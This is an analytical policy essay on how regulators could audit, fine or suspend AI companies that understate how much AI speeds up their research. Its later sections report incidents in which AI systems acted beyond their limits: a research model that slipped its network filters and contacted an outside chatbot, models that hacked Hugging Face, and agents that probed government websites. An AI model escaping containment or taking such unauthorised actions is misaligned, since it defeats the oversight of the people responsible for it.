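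Managers also have a more selfish reason for caution, because the company receives most of the gain and they may personally go to prison. In the cases of false accounts that Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied, the US Department of Justice brought criminal charges against 558 individuals but only 41 companies. To illustrate with invented shareholdings, suppose a lie raises a company's value by $1 billion. A manager who owns 0.01% of the shares gains $100,000, which is poor compensation for even a small risk of prison. A founder who owns 2% gains $20 million, or $2 billion if the lie is worth $100 billion. Personal penalties would therefore deter ordinary managers much better than founders, provided prosecutors could prove what the accused knew.

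### Certain punishment and severe punishment

Becker's risk-neutral offender responds equally to a doubling of *p* and a doubling of *F*, but research on crime suggests that real offenders respond more to *p*. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the evidence, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little reason to think that making long prison sentences even longer deters many people. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary also found good evidence that more police reduce crime, but much weaker evidence that harsher sentences do.

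Nagin's conclusion is about the chance of getting caught, which is narrower than *p*. For a speedup report, the equivalent is the chance that somebody checks the figure and contradicts it. The evidence that a higher chance of conviction after arrest deters crime is less clear. A regulator following this research would therefore spend money on finding false reports before spending more on punishing them.

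These reviews cover mostly street crime, and their results may not apply to companies. Many offenders act on impulse or don't know the penalty, and the tenth year of a prison sentence is too far away to influence them much. An AI company has lawyers who can look up the maximum fine and multiply it by the probability of being fined. Studies of longer prison sentences also don't show what would happen if a legislature raised a fine from $1 million to $1 billion. A company might respond to that increase much as Becker's model predicts.

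Quick exposure would help even if the race lasted only a year or two, because a regulator could act before the company became too powerful to punish. But even certain exposure can't make up for a sanction smaller than the gain from a false report, and exposure can't be close to certain while the reported speedup is so open to interpretation.

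## Can checks be designed so that honest reporting pays?

A regulator that cannot raise the fine can still choose which reports to check, how often, and what evidence to demand. Economists call this kind of problem costly state verification, where one side knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check.

### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who funds a project whose result only the borrower sees. An audit reveals the result perfectly but costs money. If repayment varied among unaudited results, the borrower would always report the one that required the smallest payment. Repayment must therefore be the same for every unaudited result, and a borrower who wants to pay less must accept an audit. The best contract of this kind resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower repays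 a fixed sum if the project does well, and is audited, much as in bankruptcy, after reporting a poor result.

Audits of borrowers target low reported results because those reports save the borrower money. A low speedup figure likewise benefits the company, so a regulator should audit figures below a threshold of 2 and can accept higher ones without an audit. Companies that honestly report a high speedup then cannot be wrongly accused, so a smaller fine is enough to deter lying.

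When people are tempted to exaggerate, checks should focus on high claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a numerical example with three levels of claim, in which the best policy hardly ever audits the lowest.

If the regulator audited only reported speedups of 1.8 and 1.9, a liar would report 1.7, so every figure below 2 needs some chance of an audit. That chance can be smaller for very low figures, because bigger lies are easier to contradict. By contrast, *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) found that when richer people pay more, the chance of an audit should fall as declared wealth rises.

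### How many audits are enough

Under Townsend's basic contract, the investor audits every low report, but random audits can be cheaper. A liar who is certain to be audited does clearly worse than an honest reporter, so the investor can save money by auditing somewhat less often without making lying worthwhile. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) showed that under very general conditions the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

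To apply this to speedup reports, write *a* for the share of low reports that the regulator audits. Write *d* for the extra probability of a fine that an audit creates if the low report is false. The detection probability *p* is then *a* × *d*, and lying does not pay if

a ≥ G ÷ (d × F)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false low report is worth $500 million to a company and *d* is 0.6. If the fine is $1 billion, the regulator has to audit at least 83% of low reports. If the fine is $365 million, which is a year of daily penalties under the FRONTIER Act, the formula gives 228%, so no audit rate is high enough. Even if every low report were audited, the company's expected fines would be only $219 million.

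A *d* of 0.6 is also far above the 2.75% calculated earlier for a small lie. At 2.75%, a $1 billion fine would deter only lies worth up to $27.5 million, even if the regulator audited every low report.

Random selection saves few audits when there are so few developers. If three companies file low reports each year, an audit rate of 83% saves about one audit every two years. Random selection is more useful when reports are frequent. If each quarterly report has a 25% chance of an audit, a company that has to keep lying for a year has a 68% chance of facing at least one, though the chance is only 25% for a company that needs to lie for a single quarter.

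The threat of audits must also last. If it deters lying, auditors will find almost no false reports, and a legislature looking for savings may cut the audits even though they were keeping companies honest.

Rewards for honesty are harder to use here than in Mookherjee and Png's model, where an audit reveals the truth. If audits miss 40% of liars, those liars collect the reward too. A regulator could reasonably refund an honest company's audit costs, but a large bonus would make false low reports more attractive.

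### When the penalty is too small

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied how to award a prize when the largest penalty for lying is smaller than the prize. Several candidates compete for a grant or scholarship, and each privately knows how much good would come of choosing them. The awarding body learns the truth about the winner afterwards but can take back only a fraction *c* of the prize, such as the remaining years of a scholarship.

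If the body simply chose the highest claim, everyone would claim the maximum. A weak candidate has almost no chance with an honest claim and so has little to lose by lying. To keep candidates honest, the rules have to satisfy

chance of winning with an honest claim ≥ (1 − c) × chance of winning with the best claim

The body therefore has to give weak candidates a real chance. If there are many candidates, the best method is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a certain bar, add some of the others, and draw the winner at random. If there are only a few, the body should choose the candidate with the highest claim, but treat all claims above an upper limit as equal, and do the same for all claims below a lower limit.

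For an AI company, the prize is freedom from the duties that begin at a speedup of 2. In the example above, the regulator could take back an average of $219 million of the $500 million prize, so *c* is about 44%. A company above the threshold would therefore do better to lie unless it could report honestly and still keep at least 56% of the prize, which means that its duties could cost it no more than $219 million.

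The regulator can improve these odds by auditing before it grants the exemption. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare their model with one by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in which the check comes before the award, so a liar who fails it never receives the prize. A company would then lose *G* as well as paying *F*, and the required audit rate would be

a ≥ G ÷ [d × (F + G)]

With the $365 million fine, this lowers the figure from 228% to 96%, so the fine becomes just large enough to deter lying. But an audit like METR's takes eleven weeks. Making companies wait for the result would delay honest ones, while letting them carry on would let dishonest ones benefit for eleven weeks.

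### Records instead of one judgment

These calculations depend on *d*, which stays low as long as an audit only weighs one expert's opinion against another's. A regulator could raise *d* by asking for records that auditors can check separately.

Any reported speedup *r* implies a claim about how fast the company would have progressed without AI. With both paces measured as multiples of the company's past pace,

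pace without AI = actual pace ÷ r

Dated scores on internal benchmarks show the actual pace. Records of staff and computing power limit what the company can plausibly claim about its pace without AI. The next table compares two hypothetical companies that both report a speedup of 1.9.

| True speedup | Actual pace | True pace without AI | Pace without AI implied by reporting 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
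| 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.07 | 1.68 |

The company at 3.0 has to explain why it would have become 68% faster without AI. If its hiring and chip purchases grew at their usual rates, it has no obvious explanation. It would have to falsify the benchmark scores or invent extra staff and chips, which would have to match its tax returns and its suppliers' invoices. The company at 2.1 only has to claim a 21% improvement instead of 10%, and a few good hires might explain that.

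Chan and colleagues discuss several suitable records, most of which companies already keep or could easily compile. Frontier developers probably track computing power carefully, since large training runs take months of planning. If AI is doing more of the research, more computing power should go to running models inside the company. Comparing this internal use with the computing power used to serve customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth.

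Personnel departments know how many researchers a company has, and outsiders can estimate the number from LinkedIn. The capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, should rise as AI replaces labour. Standard tax definitions of research make this share easier to compare between companies. Software could record how researchers divide their time, for example between writing code and reviewing AI-written code.

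None of these records can be converted directly into a speedup. Chan and colleagues note that the capital share also rises when chips become more expensive, and that a company may hire more researchers as AI makes each of them more valuable. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The next table lists some ways they could do this.

| Record | How a company could distort it | What an auditor could compare it with |
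|---|---|---|
| Computing power by use | Label research as product testing | Job logs and cloud bills |
| Headcount | Count sales engineers as researchers | Payroll records and LinkedIn |
| Capital share | Book research computing as a cost of serving customers | Audited accounts and tax returns |
| Researchers' time | Use AI on machines without tracking software | Interviews and AI usage logs |
| Dated benchmark scores | Test a strong model late, or never | Stored models and the dates when staff began using them |

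Independent records also reduce measurement error. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspection like METR's has an error of 0.5, and that two sets of records each give an estimate with an independent error of 0.8. The best weighted average of the three estimates has an error of about 0.37. If the regulator still wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, the chance of flagging a company that reports 1.9 when the true figure is 3.0 rises from 71% to 90%. If the true figure is 2.1, the chance rises only from 11% to 13%. The improvement would be smaller if the errors were related, as with several assessors who share the same logs.

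Linked records could make a bigger difference in court. Experts can disagree about a speedup, but a company that reports 400 researchers while paying 250 has misstated a fact. If investigators could prove nine in ten flagged cases and officials punished three quarters of those, *d* would be about 61% for the large lie, close to the 0.6 assumed above, but only 9% for the small one. Deterring a small lie that gains a company $500 million would then take a fine of about $5.6 billion and an audit of every low report. That estimate is optimistic, because a company telling a small lie may not need to falsify any record.

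### Cheap checks and full audits

A regulator could check the records of every company that reports a low speedup and save full audits for those whose records don't match their reports. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) analyses a similar system for taxes. Firms report their profits and classify themselves, for instance by saying how much of their spending counts as research. The tax authority can fully audit the profits or, at a lower cost, check the classification against other sources and do a full audit if they don't match.

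Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that using such data naively can be worse than ignoring it. If the authority audits one class of firms less often, other firms will claim to belong to that class and also understate their profits. To prevent this, the authority has to check every report below a certain profit level, either by auditing the firm fully or by verifying the data. Similarly, a regulator that excused AI companies from audits because they used little computing power internally would give them a reason to label internal use as something else.

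A cheap check can deter false reports as well as a full audit if the regulator uses it often enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cheap check finds a mismatch in half of all false reports, and that the full audit that follows leads to a fine 60% of the time. Running the cheap check on every low report then gives a *p* of 30%, the same as fully auditing half of them. If most companies are honest and their records match, the regulator would carry out very few full audits.

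### Comparing rivals

Reports from several companies can also help a regulator decide where to look. Suppose three companies have similar staff, chips and benchmark gains. If two report speedups of about 2.4 and the third reports 1.9, the third is the obvious one to audit. The gap alone doesn't prove that its report is false, since the company may be worse at using AI or may have chosen a different method.

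Comparisons also fail if all three companies report 1.9 to stay below the threshold, because none of them then stands out.

Measurements can disagree even when everyone reports honestly. IFP noted that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A regulator would have to set common definitions before it could interpret such a difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to use a standard method to collect data such as staff surveys.

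### Comparing what a company tells different audiences

A company that tells regulators it is slow and investors that it is fast creates evidence against itself. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) advises companies about this danger and describes a precedent involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary.

In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the vehicle had stopped on impact, although it had to give federal and state regulators an accurate account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the regulatory record with the public statements. It found the differences were enough to support the allegation that Cruise had knowingly misled investors. The decision only let the case proceed and did not establish fraud, but it shows how mismatched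 statements can help prove what a company knew, which is the hardest step in a speedup case.

The court dismissed complaints about describing the cars as "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. But the court could test whether the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because that term has a technical definition. A law that precisely defined research speedup and required companies to use the same definition with investors would make their statements similarly testable.

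Lawyers will adapt to this. Pao and colleagues recommend that companies use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to judge it against a formal definition. A company that follows this advice could tell investors that AI is "transforming" its research, which is consistent with a reported speedup of either 1.4 or 3.

### Keeping records and holding a deposit

A later audit may be more accurate than an immediate one. Auditors could test stored models with better benchmarks and see whether the acceleration continued. Old technical details are also less useful to competitors, so a company has less reason to withhold them.

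The regulator would have to make sure the records survived unchanged. To protect its secrets, a company could keep the records on its own computers and file a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the records. The hash would expose later tampering, but not a record that was false when the company made it.

But a two-year wait cuts the fine's deterrent value by about half, given the 12% return and the invented 20% yearly chance of escaping punishment used earlier. To deter equally well, the later audit has to be about twice as likely to expose the lie as an audit now.

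A deposit would reduce this problem. The company would pay it when filing a low report and get it back after passing the later check. A company that went bankrupt or became very powerful could not avoid paying, because the government would already have the money. Border and Sobel's audit schemes have a similar feature. The person audited generally gets a rebate afterward, but never more than they paid in.

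The required deposit depends on *d*. Suppose the regulator audits every low report, *d* is 0.6 and the maximum fine is $365 million. To deter a false report that would gain the company $500 million, the deposit has to be about $468 million, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. If the government pays 4% interest on the deposit (an invented figure) and the company needs a 12% return, tying up the money costs the company about $37 million a year.

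With the 9% calculated for a small lie, the deposit would have to be $5.2 billion and would cost about $416 million a year. Honest and dishonest companies would both bear this cost when they filed a low report, so the deposit might well deter lying, but mainly by making all low reports expensive. A court might also treat a forfeited deposit as a fine and ask whether it was proportionate.

### Compelled access

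All these checks assume that the company hands over its records, but it may refuse an outsider who only asks. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) is a letter of 4 December in which Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White repeated the company's earlier argument that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers.

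The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the committee from seeing it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed going further and subpoenaing Anthropic. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and ignoring one can lead to punishment. It would be most useful for proving what managers believed, because it could be used to obtain private drafts, forecasts and emails, though not an estimate that nobody had made.

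After a series of incidents, lawmakers had sent several letters to AI companies by August 2026 but had held no hearing and issued no subpoena, according to TNW, a technology news site. A letter to the Speaker of the House, published by Rep. Casar's office, called for the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath.

A subpoena aimed only at Anthropic could discourage openness. TNW noted that every fact Congress was asking about had come from the companies' own blog posts. Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily, and if that led to a subpoena, its competitors might decide not to invite evaluators. A standing power over every frontier developer would avoid this, because a company could not escape it by staying quiet.

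Such powers already exist for other purposes. Pao and colleagues describe a compulsory inquiry into AI companion chatbots that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened in September 2025. The agency used a law that lets it demand detailed information about business practices without alleging a violation. The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time, which would suit routine checks better than a subpoena issued after suspicion arises.

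Access to documents is more useful if the important ones exist. Connecticut's recently enacted SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues. A similar rule could require managers to record their best estimate of the speedup, and the reasons for it, on the day they file a report. This would make it much harder for them to claim later that they had never settled on a number.

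### What the checks would cost

The most serious risk to a company is that its secrets could leak. If White is right that the redacted details could accelerate other developers, a leak would also speed up the research that the regulator is trying to watch. Auditors could work on the company's premises and leave without copies, though they would still remember what they had read.

Audits would not require many people. If every audit took as much work as METR's, auditing five developers every quarter would take about 11 full-time people. But people who understand frontier research and don't work for one of the companies are scarce. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced AI, at least $84 million a year, though that money would also have to cover many other tasks.

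If the regulator can audit only some of the companies, it may also need to change their incentives. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an authority that divides a resource among several people but can check only a fixed number of them. The authority's best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to what each person receives.

Somebody also has to check the auditors, who may save effort or avoid offending a company they want to visit again. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) presents a model in which auditors work harder if the people who rely on them commit in advance to checking their work more. A regulator could have a second team repeat part of a randomly chosen audit, though this would give more people access to the company's secrets.

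Honest companies with low speedups would bear most of the burden, because the audits concentrate on low reports. Many of them may be smaller developers with less staff time to spare for interviews and data requests. Their researchers would also have to accept software that records how they spend the day, which Chan and colleagues say could raise privacy concerns. The regulator could refund the direct costs and start with the cheap record checks. But it could not excuse companies from checks just because they seemed to have low speedups, since a company hiding a high speedup would try to look the same.

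## Would suspensions or lower stakes deter where fines do not?

A government could take time from a company instead of money. Suppose that understating its speedup lets a company work without restrictions for *k* extra months, and that a regulator punishes a proven lie by suspending the company's research for *S* months. The suspension deters a risk-neutral company when

p × S ≥ k

The value of a month multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A regulator would therefore not have to prove whether a month is worth $116 million or $15 billion to the company, which it would have to do for a fine based on the gain.

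If a lie gains the company two months, a three-month suspension deters it only when *p* is at least 67%. At lower, more realistic values of *p*, the suspension has to last much longer.

| p | Suspension that deters a two-month gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 years |
| 3.8% (the running example) | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 10 months |
| 67% | 3 months |

Suspensions avoid the asset limit, since a company that could never pay $13 billion can still stop its training runs. But they don't make detection more likely. At a *p* of 5%, the company's loss from a suspension has to be 20 times its gain from the false report, just as with a fine.

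Lengthening a suspension also eventually stops adding to its deterrent effect. A developer that has fallen a year behind may already have lost its customers and its best researchers, so a second year of suspension would do it little further harm. If a company has nothing left to lose after 12 months (an invented figure), the longest head start that any suspension can deter at a *p* of 5% is about 18 days.

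Wrongful suspensions would be harder to put right than wrongful fines, because a court can refund a fine with interest but can't restore a company's place in a race. An honest company in the running example has a 2.5% chance of a wrongful penalty, so with a suspension of 4.4 years it would expect to lose 1.3 months for every report it filed.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

No US law suspends AI research as a punishment for false reports. The nearest proposal is in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in the House, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of mass casualties or very large damage.

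In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making that finding. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another for the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the company asks for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

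A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by making a close copy.

Defying an order would cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's maximum for reporting violations. For one violation, that is up to about $300 million a month, while the middle estimates of the cost to Anthropic of a month's delay were $0.9 billion and $3.1 billion. A company that considered only money might therefore defy the order and pay the fine. The stronger threats are a court injunction and, for people who wilfully defy an order, up to 10 years in prison.

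These orders are a response to danger, not a punishment for lying. The Secretary couldn't suspend a company just because it had reported 1.9 instead of 2.1, but could suspend an honest company if its model was dangerous enough. Once the danger had passed, the Secretary would have to lift the order even if the company had lied. The bill's list of catastrophic risks covers help with weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised models, and models that evade control, but not fast research in itself.

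According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an independent verifier who judges a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An investigation of the model could then show how quickly the company had built it, which might still expose a false report.

Congress could write a separate suspension for false reports, with the same time limits. A provisional order followed by one final order lasts at most 135 days. If *p* is 5%, a suspension of that length would deter lies that gain up to about seven days, or up to 27 days if *p* is 20%.

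The emergency power could even make lying more attractive. If a high reported speedup led the Secretary to examine a company's models more closely, a low report would reduce the chance of an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reduced the chance of a 135-day order by 10 percentage points. The lie would then spare the company an average of 13.5 days under an order.

### What stopping involves

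OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives some idea of what a suspension would require. On 20 September, an internal research model meant to work offline found a gap in the company's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

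Even a company willing to stop a training run had trouble doing so quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

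A suspension order would also have to define what counts as stopping. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended, which suggests that a three-month suspension could delay a company's work by more than three months. Some safety research may also stop unless the order exempts it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting in August.

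The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's developer API, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A similar suspension would take research time from a company that had lied to gain it, with little effect on its customers.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was obeying a suspension. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. A regulator would need its own access to the company's data centres or computing records to enforce a suspension.

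OpenAI chose to pause, set the terms and decided when to start again, so the episode doesn't show how a company would respond to an order it opposed. It does suggest that even short stops are costly. The company had already described "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August. But an eleven-day suspension would deter very little as a punishment. At a *p* of 5%, it would outweigh gains of only up to about 13 hours. The running example requires a suspension of 4.4 years, roughly 145 times as long.

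### Would a government suspend its own leading company?

A company will discount a threat it doesn't expect the government to carry out. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". Trump was talking about slowing AI in general, not about punishing one company for a false report. But a government that sees its AI companies as a national advantage would give up some of that advantage by suspending one.

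The problem is partly timing. Before a company reports, the government benefits from threatening a long suspension. Once it has caught the company lying, carrying out the threat can't prevent that lie and mostly helps foreign rivals, which the company can foresee.

In the running example, the *p* of 3.8% assumes that officials punish every company they accuse. If they would suspend only one in four (an invented figure), *p* falls to about 1%, and deterring a two-month gain takes a suspension of more than 17 years. A longer suspension would damage the country's lead more, so officials would be even less likely to impose it. The threat is weakest against the country's most advanced developer, whose speedup the government probably most needs to know.

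Governments have hesitated in similar cases. In 2013 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the economy.

The threat of suspension might still work. The United States has several leading developers, so it could suspend one without stopping the others. Officials might also fear a company that hides how fast its AI is improving more than they fear losing a few months to China. Congress could make the suspension automatic, although it could also change the law when a suspension was due. A milder order could forbid the company to use its chips for automated research but let it use them for safety work or for customers. Such an order would harm the country less, and officials would be more willing to impose it, but it would also harm the company less.

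### Review instead of a halt

A government could also reduce *G*, what a company gains by lying. At a *p* of 5%, the EU's maximum fine of about $1.5 billion for Anthropic already deters any lie worth less than $75 million. If a government could bring *G* below $75 million, it would not need a larger fine or a suspension.

The simplest approach is to make the consequences of reporting a high figure milder. At $3.1 billion a month, a three-month restriction that follows an honest report 20% of the time gives Anthropic a *G* of about $1.9 billion. If a high report instead led to an outside review that ran alongside the research and cost $50 million, the break-even fine would fall from $37 billion to $1 billion. The review must not delay the research, because a one-week delay would cost about $720 million and raise the break-even fine back above $14 billion.

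If the review also had a 2% chance of ending in the same three-month restriction, that would add about $190 million to *G*. The regulator can avoid this only if honest and dishonest companies face the same chance of a halt, for instance by basing halts on tests of dangerous abilities that every developer has to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. A company couldn't escape this duty by reporting a lower speedup.

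The government could go further and reward companies for reporting high speedups, for example by helping them protect their models from theft. A benefit worth *B* would reduce the gain from understating to *G* − *B*. But if *B* were too large, companies with low speedups would exaggerate them.

The drawback of milder consequences is that the research continues. During a review as long as METR's, which took eleven weeks, a company with a speedup of 3 makes as much progress as it would in 33 weeks without AI. If the danger is that nobody can keep up with the research, a review may finish too late.

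### Gradual duties

A government could phase the duties in gradually instead of starting them all at a threshold of 2. Suppose the full set costs a company $1 billion, and this cost builds up by $50 million for each 0.1 increase in the reported speedup from 1 to 3. The next table compares the two systems for a company at 2.1. As in the running example, measurement error is 0.4 and the regulator checks half of all reports. The costs are invented.

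| Reported speedup | Net p | Break-even fine with one threshold | Gain with gradual duties | Break-even fine with gradual duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.8% | $26 billion | $100 million | $2.6 billion |
| 1.7 | 10.5% | $9.5 billion | $200 million | $1.9 billion |
| 1.5 | 19.6% | $5.1 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 40.8% | $2.5 billion | $550 million | $1.3 billion |

Spreading out the duties cuts the fine needed to deter the smallest useful lie by 90%, because small lies, which are the hardest to detect, then bring little benefit.

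However, gradual duties give more companies a reason to lie. A company at 1.7, already below a threshold of 2, would save $50 million by reporting 1.6. The regulator might then receive many slightly false reports instead of a few seriously misleading ones. That would be an improvement for some purposes, since figures that are all 0.1 too low still show the trend.

Some duties are also hard to scale. A government can scale the frequency of outside reviews or the share of computing power that a company must spend on safety research, but a partial halt is much harder to impose. Under a sliding scale, companies with low speedups would also have some duties that a threshold would spare them.

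### Confidential and pooled reports

Keeping reports confidential removes only part of the gain from understating the speedup. A high figure no longer alarms the public or helps rivals, but the company can still avoid its legal duties by reporting a low one. It also no longer has to show investors the same low figure, so it could be more tempted to understate.

Pooling the reports into industry-wide aggregates, as Chan and colleagues suggest for some measures, would further reduce the gain from lying. Suppose five companies report, and duties begin for all of them when their average speedup reaches 2. A company that reports 1.9 instead of 2.1 lowers the average by only 0.04. If the average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 (an invented range), that lie has a 4% chance of keeping the average below the threshold. The expected gain then falls from $1 billion to $40 million,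 and the break-even fine at a *p* of 3.8% falls from $26 billion to about $1.1 billion.

But all five companies want a low average. If each understated its figure by 0.2, together they would have a 20% chance of avoiding the duties. Pooling also means that fast companies can trigger duties for slow ones. If nobody sees the individual reports, nobody can check them, so *p* falls to zero. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key officials. This would partly solve the problem, since auditors could check each figure before adding it to the total.

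### Duties that bind every rival

A delay hurts a company largely by letting competitors get ahead, so a duty that delays all of them hurts each one less. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

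Suppose that duties begin for every developer as soon as any one of them reports a speedup of 2 or more. A company can then avoid the duties by lying only if all of its rivals report less than 2. As an invented example, suppose a delay would cost the company $1 billion if it were delayed alone but $400 million if its rivals were delayed too. If there is an 80% chance that at least one rival will report 2 or more, *G* falls from $1 billion to 20% of $400 million, or $80 million. At a *p* of 5%, the break-even fine drops from $20 billion to $1.6 billion.

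This result depends on what each company expects the others to do. A company gains little by lying if it expects the others to be honest, but if it expects them all to report 1.9, its own report determines whether the duties apply, and lying is worth the full $400 million. A slow company could also exaggerate its speedup to hold back a faster rival, so a regulator would have to audit high reports as well as low ones.

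OpenAI's proposal would tie limits to a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Assessors can measure perplexity by testing a model, so they don't have to estimate what would have happened without AI. If the limits depended on perplexity, a company would have less reason to lie about its speedup, though it might hide its best model instead. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

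Getting competitors to agree is also difficult. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might not reach a consensus. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law imposing the same duties on everyone would be safer for the companies than a private agreement.

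Foreign developers are the hardest to include. A duty that binds every American company harms each one less than a duty that binds it alone, but it puts more of the country's lead at risk, so the government may be less willing to enforce it. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but that is far short of a joint limit on research. IFP wants the two countries to develop guidelines together and prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to develop the verification technology, so a reliable check on Chinese companies probably won't be available soon.

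### Honest reports and useful reports

All of these options reduce the consequences of a high report for the company that files it, so the company loses less by being honest. In the extreme case, a report has no consequences for the company. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* comes close, since it would generally bar governments from using a report to regulate the company that filed it. *G* would then be near zero, and even a small fine might deter false reports.

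Such a report could still be valuable. A government that knew research was running three times as fast could strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, hire more experts and bring forward legislation, all without restricting the company. Several years of candid reports would also help assessors agree on definitions and reduce measurement error, making a stricter system easier to enforce later.

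The case against lowering the stakes is that the government may most need to act on a report when the danger is greatest, and a rule against using the report would prevent that. If a company is losing control of its own research, better defences elsewhere may not be enough. Companies may also not believe the promise, because a later Congress could repeal the protection and a company that had already reported a speedup of 3 couldn't take the figure back. A company that faces no consequences also has little reason to spend money on an accurate estimate.

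Between these extremes, a government can attach some consequences to the figure, but its penalties limit how large they can be. For Anthropic, with the EU's maximum fine and a *p* of 5%, the limit is the $75 million calculated above. That equals a delay of about 17 hours at $3.1 billion a month, or two and a half days at $0.9 billion. If better audits raised *p* to 20%, the limits would be about three days and ten days. A restriction lasting months would have to depend on evidence that doesn't come from the company.
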